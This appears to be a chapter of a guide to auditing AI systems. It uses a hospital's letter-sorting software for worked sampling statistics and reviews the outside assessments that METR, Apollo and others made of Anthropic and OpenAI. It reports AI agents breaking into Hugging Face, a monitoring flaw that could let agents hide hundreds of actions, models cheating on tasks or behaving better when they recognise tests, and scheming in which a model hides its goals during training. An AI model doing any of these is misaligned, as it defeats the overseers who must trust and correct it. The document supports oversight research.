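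Even if version 4.2 missed no urgent letter that version 4.1 had caught, the 95% upper bound on the rate of new misses would be about 1.2%, because the quarter contained only 250 urgent letters. That is more than the entire 1% the maker promised. Running both versions on a full year of stored letters would reduce the bound to 0.3% if there were still no new misses.

The hospital can do this only if its contract requires advance notice of updates and access to the old version during the comparison. Security fixes are an exception because delaying them could leave patient records exposed. The hospital should install them at once and, until clinicians have finished grading the disagreements, have a nurse read every letter in the routine pile the same day.

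## Examining the company from the inside

The hospital's comparison showed that version 4.2 missed six more urgent letters than version 4.1, but not why the maker released a worse version. Perhaps nobody tried the new model on handwritten letters, or perhaps a manager overruled a tester's objection to meet a delivery date. The explanation would help the hospital decide how far to trust version 4.3, and only the maker's records and staff can provide it.

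### What tests of a model can't show

Many companies have release rules, such as requiring that a new version pass a fixed set of tests and that two people then approve it. A version released without the tests may still work well, so an auditor who examines only the product won't notice that the company broke its own rule. The next version released without them may be much worse.

Auditors also can't test a model they haven't heard of, such as one that staff use internally before release. METR's Frontier Risk Report covered internal models, but METR relied on each company to provide its most capable one. An auditor can check a company's list of models against its computing records and logs of which models staff have recently used.

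Employees may have warned of a problem that no longer shows up in tests. Suppose a tester at the company reported that the software gave low scores to letters in broken English. The developers added a few dozen such letters to the training data, and the next test, which used similar letters, found no problem. An auditor who read the tester's report would try other kinds of unusual English, which an auditor with access only to the finished software would have no particular reason to do.

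The evaluation company Apollo Research argues in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) that "scheming", in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers don't want, may be easier to detect partway through training than in the final model. By the end of training, the model may be careful about when it misbehaves, and its reasoning may be too obscure to reveal its aims. Apollo is very uncertain about this but thinks it likely.

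One proposal is for outsiders to examine intermediate versions of the model, the training data and the developers' decisions during training. Examining the decisions is called a process review. Developers who notice alarming reasoning may train the model on examples of nicer reasoning. Each correction can be sensible, but after enough of them the model may have learned only to write reasoning that doesn't alarm anyone. A log of the corrections is the simplest way for an outsider to find out how many there were.

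Apollo expects companies to share such a log more readily than their training data, because they could remove the sensitive parts. But nobody yet knows how many corrections are too many. Apollo also intends to do these assessments itself, so it would benefit from demand for them.

The equivalent for the hospital is a count of failed attempts. Suppose a version of the software misses 1.5% of urgent letters. In a test on 400 urgent letters, it has about a 15% chance of missing three or fewer and appearing to meet the 1% claim. If the maker tests eight equally faulty versions, each on a new set of 400, the chance that at least one passes is about 73%. The maker can then release a version that passed, with a genuine test report. To see the problem, the auditor would need either the other seven reports or a new set of letters.

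### Reading decisions, sampling records and interviewing staff

An auditor can reconstruct a single decision, such as the release of version 4.2 of a system, by asking for the release rules, the test results, the messages about them and the approval, and putting them in date order. If the approval is dated 3 March and the test report 10 March, somebody approved the version before seeing the results.

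Reading a decision also shows how much evidence supported it. In a risk report in February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research because it couldn't easily do the work of the company's entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that Anthropic based this judgment mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff, because most of its tests of autonomy had become too easy to be informative. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report to match the updated review.

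Nobody can reconstruct every decision, so auditors take samples. Suppose the maker has made 500 release decisions in five years, counting every new model, filter and cut-off score, and that its rules require a clinician to check each one. In 25 cases, nobody did. If the auditor picks 25 decisions at random, the chance of missing all the skipped checks is:

(475 ÷ 500) × (474 ÷ 499) × … × (451 ÷ 476) ≈ 0.27

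The auditor would therefore find no violations about 27% of the time, even though the maker broke its rule in one case out of 20. A sample of 50 would reduce that chance to about 7%, and a sample of 56 to just under 5%. If a sample of 25 contains no violations, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the maker skipped no more than about 55 of the 500 checks.

Skipped checks often cluster, which can help the auditor find them. If 20 of the 25 skipped checks fell among the 60 decisions that the maker took in the week before a deadline, a random sample of 25 from those 60 would almost certainly include at least one. That sample would not give a reliable estimate of the maker's overall rate of skipped checks, so an auditor who also needs that rate should take one random sample of all decisions and another of the rushed ones. As with rerun tests, the auditor should always include the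 few decisions that matter most, such as the release of the version the hospital uses.

All these figures assume that the maker's list of 500 decisions is complete. A sample of records can't include a change that nobody recorded. To look for such changes, the auditor can find dates on which the hospital's stored letters suddenly received different scores and ask the maker for the paperwork behind each shift.

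Interviews can uncover information that nobody wrote down. The people who ran the tests usually know more about them than the manager who signed the summary. Asking about events helps more than asking for opinions. For example, an auditor can ask an employee about the last release they wanted to delay and what happened next. The auditor should then look for an email or test record that confirms the answer. Employees will probably reveal less if a manager sits in on the interview.

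Who chooses the interviewees matters as much as what the auditor asks. Suppose 10 of the maker's 40 developers know about a skipped test. If the auditor picks eight developers at random, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them knows. If the maker picks the eight, the chance may be zero, because the maker can leave out everyone who knows.

### METR's report on Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR wanted to learn how much Anthropic's own models were speeding up the development of their successors. If the speedup is large, dangerous abilities could appear before the company has safeguards for them. Outsiders can't measure the speedup from public models, because the newest models and the research process are inside the company.

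The work ran from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic provided data on training and computing power, scores for unreleased models, and interviews with its staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also read the public version and a private version of the risk report that Anthropic issued in August. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR's finding that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", a conclusion that only someone with access to the private material could have reached.

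METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The unreleased models affected the result. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.7 times in its documentation for an earlier release, Haiku 5.5, and Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump.

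METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that the use of AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the causes simply add up, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. Staff said that AI mostly assists researchers and doesn't yet make the main contributions on its own, though they saw signs that this could change soon.

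In informal polls on Slack, the company's internal chat, employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount. An auditor who interviewed staff but read no records could easily have reported that figure.

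The estimate may also be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement in everything else, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. The estimate could be too low if research automation keeps speeding up. METR saw nothing likely to halt the trend within 12 months, but it said it wasn't confident, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work.

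Readers can check very little of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say that the redactions mattered, and it said the public has to rely on its judgment more than it considers ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

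That second reason is fair, since the finding is that faster development is dangerous. But it leaves the public with a conclusion based on evidence that the examined company selected. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine the evidence, so another team with the same files might have reached a noticeably different number.

OpenAI's figures on the same subject are a useful comparison because they are the company's own measurements. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The account is detailed and includes weak results, such as a 25% success rate on one kind of programming. However, OpenAI decided what to measure and publish, and readers have no outside judgment on whether something important is missing. In Anthropic's case, METR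 could at least tell readers that something important was missing.

### Employee-level access at Anthropic

Three weeks before that report, Anthropic announced a separate arrangement that gave six METR staff company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic said in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) that employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models.

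The October arrangement gives METR better publication terms than it had for the November report, when Anthropic could remove any non-public information. Under the October terms, Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand and can't veto publication. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the missing material. Readers should check which terms apply to any METR report about Anthropic, especially as McCandlish has said the two pieces of work are separate.

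METR is the only evaluator with this much access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute publicly.
- The top tier adds employee-level access.

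SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report, is in the lowest tier. Anthropic lists freedom to publish without prior restriction among the conditions an outside evaluator should meet, and SecureBio's review does not meet that condition. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

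Anthropic compared the arrangement with banking, where regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison is generous, because a bank can't choose its examiners or dismiss them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs also objects that banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people will struggle just to keep up with a leading AI company's internal documents.

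### Six days at OpenAI

METR had already seen how a shortage of time affects an investigation when two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research looked into the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's invitation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the conditions of the investigation in unusual detail.

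OpenAI first planned one two-day visit, then invited the team back for two more. It set the scope as seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure, and OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. METR, which takes no payment from AI companies, used roughly $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free.

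The extra visits made a difference. After the first, the investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had compiled the data. After the second, they reported gaps, and OpenAI then provided a more complete set. Ajeya Cotra, one of the two METR staff, said the team learned some of the most important facts, such as the complex way the agents organised themselves, only on the last day. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* also reports that the team could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices and stayed until ten each night.

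The team had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. To read everything in six days, each of the three people would have had to read about 72 transcripts a day, and then the messages. They gave most of the reading to AI agents. Their main tool was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

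Wijk and colleagues write that these agents are often unreliable. Wijk said the tool was "very credulous" and often accepted the reasoning of the agents it was studying. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote that its analysis was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The team did not notice the tool lying but was not confident it would have caught a lie. Greenblatt had no strong reason to think the tool would sabotage the work, but he expects that future investigators probably won't be able to say the same.

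As with any AI grader, investigators can check a random sample of the tool's answers by hand. The team used random samples for some questions, and for one of these it found the feature it was looking for in nine of 30 agents' records. With so few records, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%, so the feature was common, but the sample is too small to establish how common. The investigators could also have used a tool from a different company, though a model unrelated to the agents under investigation can still be misled by false claims.

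OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The private report quoted the agents' written reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 word-for-word quotations in the public report, so the team paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. The team stated that, beyond what the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the team's conclusions. That statement makes this report much easier to judge than the one about Anthropic.

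The investigators also disclosed that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this worry affected decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Readers should probably trust the facts in the report but be more careful with its tone and emphasis, which OpenAI also commented on before publication.

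The narrow scope is the more serious limit. The whole episode lasted about two months. OpenAI covered all of it in its own report, but in less depth, and the investigators neither saw that report beforehand nor checked its claims. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told The New York Times that the later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure was probably more important for judging how serious the episode was and whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

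According to The Decoder, METR had already said that in a full investigation, outsiders should find out how the misbehaviour unfolded and why it arose, including whether particular training caused it. They would need to run the models involved and examine the training data. The six-day investigation dealt mostly with how the attack unfolded, so it can't establish whether OpenAI's next model would do the same.

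### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR investigation was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees: Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, and gave no details and nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing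 any company secrets. Wang said other staff would conclude that they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outside groups.

OpenAI said an internal investigation had found that three safety researchers it had fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote of "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had described, and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They said the company keeps individual cases private and would not argue the matter in public. Financial Express carries the full statement in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. Earlier, people familiar with the matter had told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI suspected the three of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, as Mowshowitz recounts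 in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

Neither side has published documents that would settle the question. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee whose job is talking to outsiders can break a confidentiality rule while doing it. If the rule was vague, the company could also enforce it selectively.

Whoever is right, the dismissals may make other staff more guarded in interviews. The most practical protection is an audit contract that states what staff may discuss with the auditor, and a promise from the company not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. One page would be enough for this at the hospital's supplier.

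### OpenAI's November agreements

On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It called the evaluators "embedded assessors" and said the work also supports its commitments under the White House Accord, in which it agreed to independent assessment of its safety controls.

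ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes how the work is divided. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Goodfire, which specialises in reading models' internal activity, will monitor and debug training runs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model is rewarded for success, and will test the company's monitoring. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will judge how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are.

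| Term | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months, with a team of six | Unclear | Unclear | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Selected models, some unreleased; training data and records; approved staff | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Versions of the model from one training run, with transcripts and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one internal; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
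| Payment | Unclear | Unclear | None, under METR's general policy | None; OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
| OpenAI's approval of assessors' staff | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Required for each person |
| Redaction | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI may ask to remove non-public information; no published results on internal-only models |
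| Escalation of disputes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI's contact person, then executives and the board's safety committee |

The many unclear entries call for caution, because readers can't allow for restrictions they don't know about. These entries matter most for Goodfire. OpenAI says Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to improve their models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Such work could be valuable without being an audit, because it needn't end in a conclusion for outsiders.

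Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* contains two terms that other evaluators could copy. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. It will also give the complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's managers can't keep a bad result from the people who oversee them, even if they keep it from the public.

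Under an unusual rule, Apollo may not publish what an employee tells it in an interview unless OpenAI formally attests that the statement is true or Apollo establishes it in another way. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Confirming interview evidence is good practice, and the rule might also protect staff from blame for a careless remark. But when an employee describes something that left no written trace, OpenAI can block publication by refusing to attest to it.

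Critics said that the programme offers much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. She considers interviews important because employees can point out what assessors have overlooked. If an unapproved employee contacts an Apollo assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the four organisations can read the company's internal Slack.

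Mother Jones objected that OpenAI can approve the research teams in many cases and gives each organisation different terms. It also pointed to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment will cover less than METR proposed in October.

OpenAI replied that no standard for embedded assessment exists yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work, said the assessors get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen according to the safety claims they are checking.

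The critics are right that this isn't what Altman promised. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's defence has some force for narrow questions, since Transluce can judge a set of alignment tests without reading the whole company's messages. The defence is weaker for Apollo, which has to find out whether models have tried to subvert their developers during internal use. The first sign of that might well be a puzzled message from one engineer to another, which an assessor can't request without knowing it exists.

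In an earlier pilot, from 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, with access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

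OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted, though they said they expected more transparency in future. Apollo's and Transluce's November terms are better on this point, because they let both organisations tell readers when a restriction has affected their conclusions.

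Transluce's staff were due to start work at OpenAI in early December 2026, so their six weeks will end in mid-January at the earliest. The two organisations plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they have not finalised the details.

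## Writing and reading the audit report

Most people who rely on an audit never see the logs, transcripts and interviews behind it. The hospital's managers, its insurer and the family doctors who send the letters have only the report, so it has to contain what they need to judge how much to trust the conclusion.

### What a report should contain

Suppose a second hospital uses the same sorting software, and the two hospitals pay for one audit. Clinicians grade 1,000 of the hospitals' letters as urgent, and the system has put none of them in the routine pile. The core of the report could fit on one page.

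| Part | Entry in the hospitals' report |
|---|---|
| Subject | Version 4.1, with a cut-off score of 0.5 and the scanning program that both hospitals use |
| Criterion | The maker's claim that the system misses fewer than 1% of urgent letters |
| Access | Given: urgency scores, logs and test records. Refused: training data |
| Methods | Two clinicians graded each letter without seeing the system's answer, and a third settled disagreements |
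| Findings | No misses among 1,000 urgent letters; the two clinicians disagreed about 31 of them |
| Conclusion | The claim is true for these two hospitals (reasonable assurance) |
| Assumptions | The logs are complete, and the hospitals kept every letter they received |
| Payments | The hospitals paid a fixed fee, and the auditor does no other work for the maker |
| Redactions | The maker removed one paragraph about a supplier, which did not affect the conclusion |

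An auditor could easily leave the refused access to training data out of the report, but it changes how a third hospital should read the result. Without that data, the auditor can't rule out that the maker trained the model on old letters from these two hospitals, in which case the software would probably do worse elsewhere.

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports on leading AI companies to follow a standard structure, and the companies to have a chance to correct factual errors before publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles go further and would give companies time to fix the problems auditors find before the report is published. This is good for users, but the auditor should still report the fault as well as the repair. If a company corrects a scanning error a week before publication and the report covers only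 the corrected version, readers won't learn that the company's own tests missed it.

### The four forms of conclusion

Financial auditors choose between four forms of conclusion, depending on whether they found a material problem (one large enough to change a reader's decision), whether they could get enough evidence, and whether the problem affects one part of the accounts or the whole.

| Form | When the auditor gives it | Example for the sorting software |
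|---|---|---|
| Unqualified (also "unmodified") | The evidence is sufficient and shows no material error | "In our opinion, the system misses fewer than 1% of urgent letters." |
| Qualified | There is a material error, or a gap in the evidence, in one part | "Except for handwritten letters, of which it misses 4%, the system misses fewer than 1%." |
| Adverse | The evidence is sufficient and shows that the claim as a whole is wrong | "The system misses 3.6% of urgent letters. The maker's claim is false." |
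| Disclaimer (a refusal to conclude) | A gap in the evidence could affect the whole claim | "The maker chose the test letters itself, so we give no conclusion." |

The exception in a qualified conclusion can matter more than it sounds. If auditors conclude that a system performs adequately except on handwritten letters, and most of the letters a hospital receives are handwritten, the exception covers most of its patients.

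A disclaimer doesn't mean that the system failed, but a maker that expects an adverse conclusion would prefer a disclaimer and can get one by withholding records. The report should therefore state what was missing and who withheld it.

### Three conclusions from the same 1,000 letters

An auditor could write this about the two hospitals:

"The audit confirms that the sorting software is safe and does not miss urgent letters."

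This overstates the findings. The auditor did not examine what happened to patients, so there is no evidence for "safe". "Does not miss" generalizes from 1,000 letters to all letters. A system that misses 0.2% of urgent letters would get through 1,000 without a miss about 14% of the time. Such a system would miss about 100 urgent letters a year across 50 hospitals of this size.

A more nervous auditor might write:

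"We reviewed a sample of letters and identified no evidence of non-compliance. Results may vary in other settings."

This statement is accurate, but it would be just as accurate if the auditor had checked 50 letters, and a system that misses 4% would pass a test of 50 about 13% of the time. The wording protects the auditor from complaints, but the hospital can't tell from it which rule the auditor had in mind or how large the sample was. The double negative also suggests limited assurance, although the auditor did enough work for a higher level.

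The evidence supports something like this:

"In our opinion, the maker's claim that version 4.1 misses fewer than 1% of urgent letters is true for the two hospitals we examined. From January to June 2026, with a cut-off score of 0.5, version 4.1 put none of their 1,000 urgent letters in the routine pile. If later letters resemble these and are independent of one another, we can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 0.3%. We did not examine other hospitals, later versions or the effects on patients."

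The auditor can be more confident in the opinion on the 1% claim than in the 0.3% figure. Letters from the same family doctor resemble one another, so 1,000 letters might carry only as much information as 333 independent ones. The bound would then be 0.9%, which still supports the maker's claim.

The limit to two hospitals matters. If the software did badly at three-quarters of all hospitals, perhaps because their scanners were older, two hospitals picked at random would both be ones where it did well about 6% of the time. Even a perfect result at two hospitals therefore can't quite rule this out at the usual 95% level. As with clinics, the solution is to add more hospitals rather than more letters from the same two.

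### Audit cards

Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, proposed a standard summary to accompany AI evaluations. It covers who the auditor is, the scope, the methods, the auditor's access and resources, the integrity of the process, and how others can review the work. They compared existing evaluation reports with this list and found that most left out important context, such as the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access.

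Brundage and colleagues similarly note that public information about leading AI systems rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or shows whether its results apply more widely.

A card makes omissions easier to see, because a blank entry stands out more than a missing paragraph. Somebody still has to check the entries, because an auditor who writes "full access" may not know about records the company never mentioned.

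### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

An auditor can also judge a company's written argument. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that Anthropic's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. The argument relied on three claims about Claude Opus 4: it was unreliable at very complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

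METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) rates each claim separately on whether the reasoning is sound, whether the information is adequate, and whether METR agrees. This lets a reviewer accept a conclusion while criticising the argument for it.

METR agreed that the risk was low, but listed three significant issues:

- Opus 4 might not need to reason in writing about bad goals in order to act on them. Training could have taught it to leave such thoughts out, and it would then have given few signs of them.
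- Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule out that the model recognised its tests and behaved better in them.
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. Either could be within a current model's reach if the company took no precautions.

METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable and partly because of its experience with earlier models.

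While reviewing Anthropic's report, METR sent the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not penalised the model for writing down misaligned reasoning. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed three significant and nine minor issues, some of them new.

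Readers can see the checklist but not Anthropic's answers. To check those answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them, but had done only one interview by publication. It revealed no substantial inconsistencies, though a single interview is weak evidence.

By March 2026, the model under review was the more capable Claude Opus 4.6. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". This time they were uncertain about one of Anthropic's main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests.

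METR had two main objections. Anthropic relied heavily on artificial scenarios without examining in depth whether the model recognised them as artificial or how that changed its behaviour. Anthropic's tests had also missed some misbehaviour, so they might have missed worse. METR had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's own tasks and the previous model in five, but it had not checked the two models in the same way.

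The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model couldn't do. It relied mainly on the survey of 16 staff. Five of them first answered that Opus 4.6 could probably, or could already, replace an entry-level researcher given better tools. Anthropic contacted the five and then reported that none of the 16 believed this. METR's March review accepted that all five had changed their answers. But in May, METR reported that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

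The survey had a more basic fault. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest probability staff could choose was "<50%". Someone who thought there was a 45% chance would have given the same answer as someone who thought there was none, so sixteen such answers can't show that a risk is very low.

METR nevertheless agreed in May that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. The hospital should notice when an audit relies on public use, because that evidence doesn't exist for a model the public hasn't used yet.

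METR published its reviews of both the original and revised versions of Anthropic's arguments. Between February and March, Anthropic's revisions let METR drop two significant and six minor issues. A reader who saw only the later review would have thought Anthropic's first argument was stronger than it was.

Some issues were resolved by information that readers can't see. Anthropic told METR privately that its tests of whether Opus 4.6 could secretly complete a harmful side task had methodological problems, and that the model had probably done worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

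### When the company removes evidence

Companies have good reasons for some redactions, since details of a safeguard can help someone get around it and details of training can help competitors. In both sabotage reviews, METR judged Anthropic's redactions by asking how much the company had removed, whether its stated reasons were right, whether the loss of information to the public was reasonable, and whether the missing material affected METR's disagreements with the report.

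In March, Anthropic removed five passages, four of them to protect intellectual property. METR thought all five redactions were defensible, although it said Anthropic could have published some of the information in one of them with little downside. Readers lost little, because the redacted information had little influence on METR's conclusions.

Anthropic removed much more from the November 2026 report on how fast it is speeding up its own research. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the cuts included most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate of how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

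Anthropic plans to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one, a threshold it said in August its models had not reached. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Because of the missing evidence, readers can't settle this disagreement themselves. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public in August, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, which is another reason to want an outsider's judgment on what it removed.

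An auditor can tell readers that a redaction matters without revealing what it covers. METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed material. According to a German reprint of its statement in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR also included a table of the key evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR added that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without giving away the redacted information.

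For the hospital, such a note could read:

"At the maker's request, we removed one finding about how the system blocks malicious letters. We accept that publishing the details would help an attacker. The finding made us less confident that the system reads every genuine letter, which is why we qualified our conclusion."

The redaction note gives the subject, the direction of the effect and its size, which is nearly all a reader needs to adjust for what was removed. Every report should include one, even when the company has removed nothing. Otherwise, a reader who finds no note can't tell whether the company made no redactions or removed the note too. Jurkovic and colleagues worked under terms that let Anthropic redact any part of their review, presumably including the note. An audit contract should bar the company from changing or removing the note, and this should be agreed before anyone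 knows the results.

When the evidence is too sensitive even to describe publicly, the auditor can still give the full report to a few people in confidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest the company's board and executives and, in some cases, regulators. The board and executives have a stake in the result, so a regulator is the better check. If a regulator gets the full report, the public still can't see the evidence, but the auditor is no longer the only outsider who has seen it.

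### Questions to ask of any AI audit report

A reader can often answer these from the report, and should ask the auditor about any that it leaves open:

- Which version and settings did the auditor examine, and are they the ones I use?
- What exact claim or standard did the auditor judge, and who wrote it?
- Does the report reach a conclusion, or does it only list results?
- What did the auditor ask for and not get?
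- Who chose the test cases, how many were there, and do they resemble mine?
- If the claim were false, how likely is it that this work would have shown it?
- What did the auditor take on trust from the company?
- Who paid, and what other business or personal ties does the auditor have with the company?
- Who could delay, change or stop publication?
- What did the company remove, and would the conclusion be different without the missing material?
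- Did the company fix anything between the first draft and the published report?
- What change or date would make the conclusion lapse, and has it already happened?

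## What happened where audits were required

The audits of AI companies described so far were mostly voluntary, so a company that expected a bad result could decline. Some governments have made audits of software or online platforms compulsory, and the oldest of these rules now have several years of results.

### New York City's law on hiring software

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), if software "substantially assists" hiring or promotion decisions, the employer must have an independent auditor test it for race and gender bias every year. The employer must also publish the results and tell applicants that it uses the software.

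The auditor's main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a New York hospital uses software to choose which applicants for clerical jobs get an interview, a group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who are chosen.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 80 | 40% | 1.00 |
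| Women | 150 | 45 | 30% | 0.75 |

Guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The hospital would have reached exactly 0.8 by selecting three more women. If the software treated men and women alike, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 20. It would take more data to judge whether the software discriminates.

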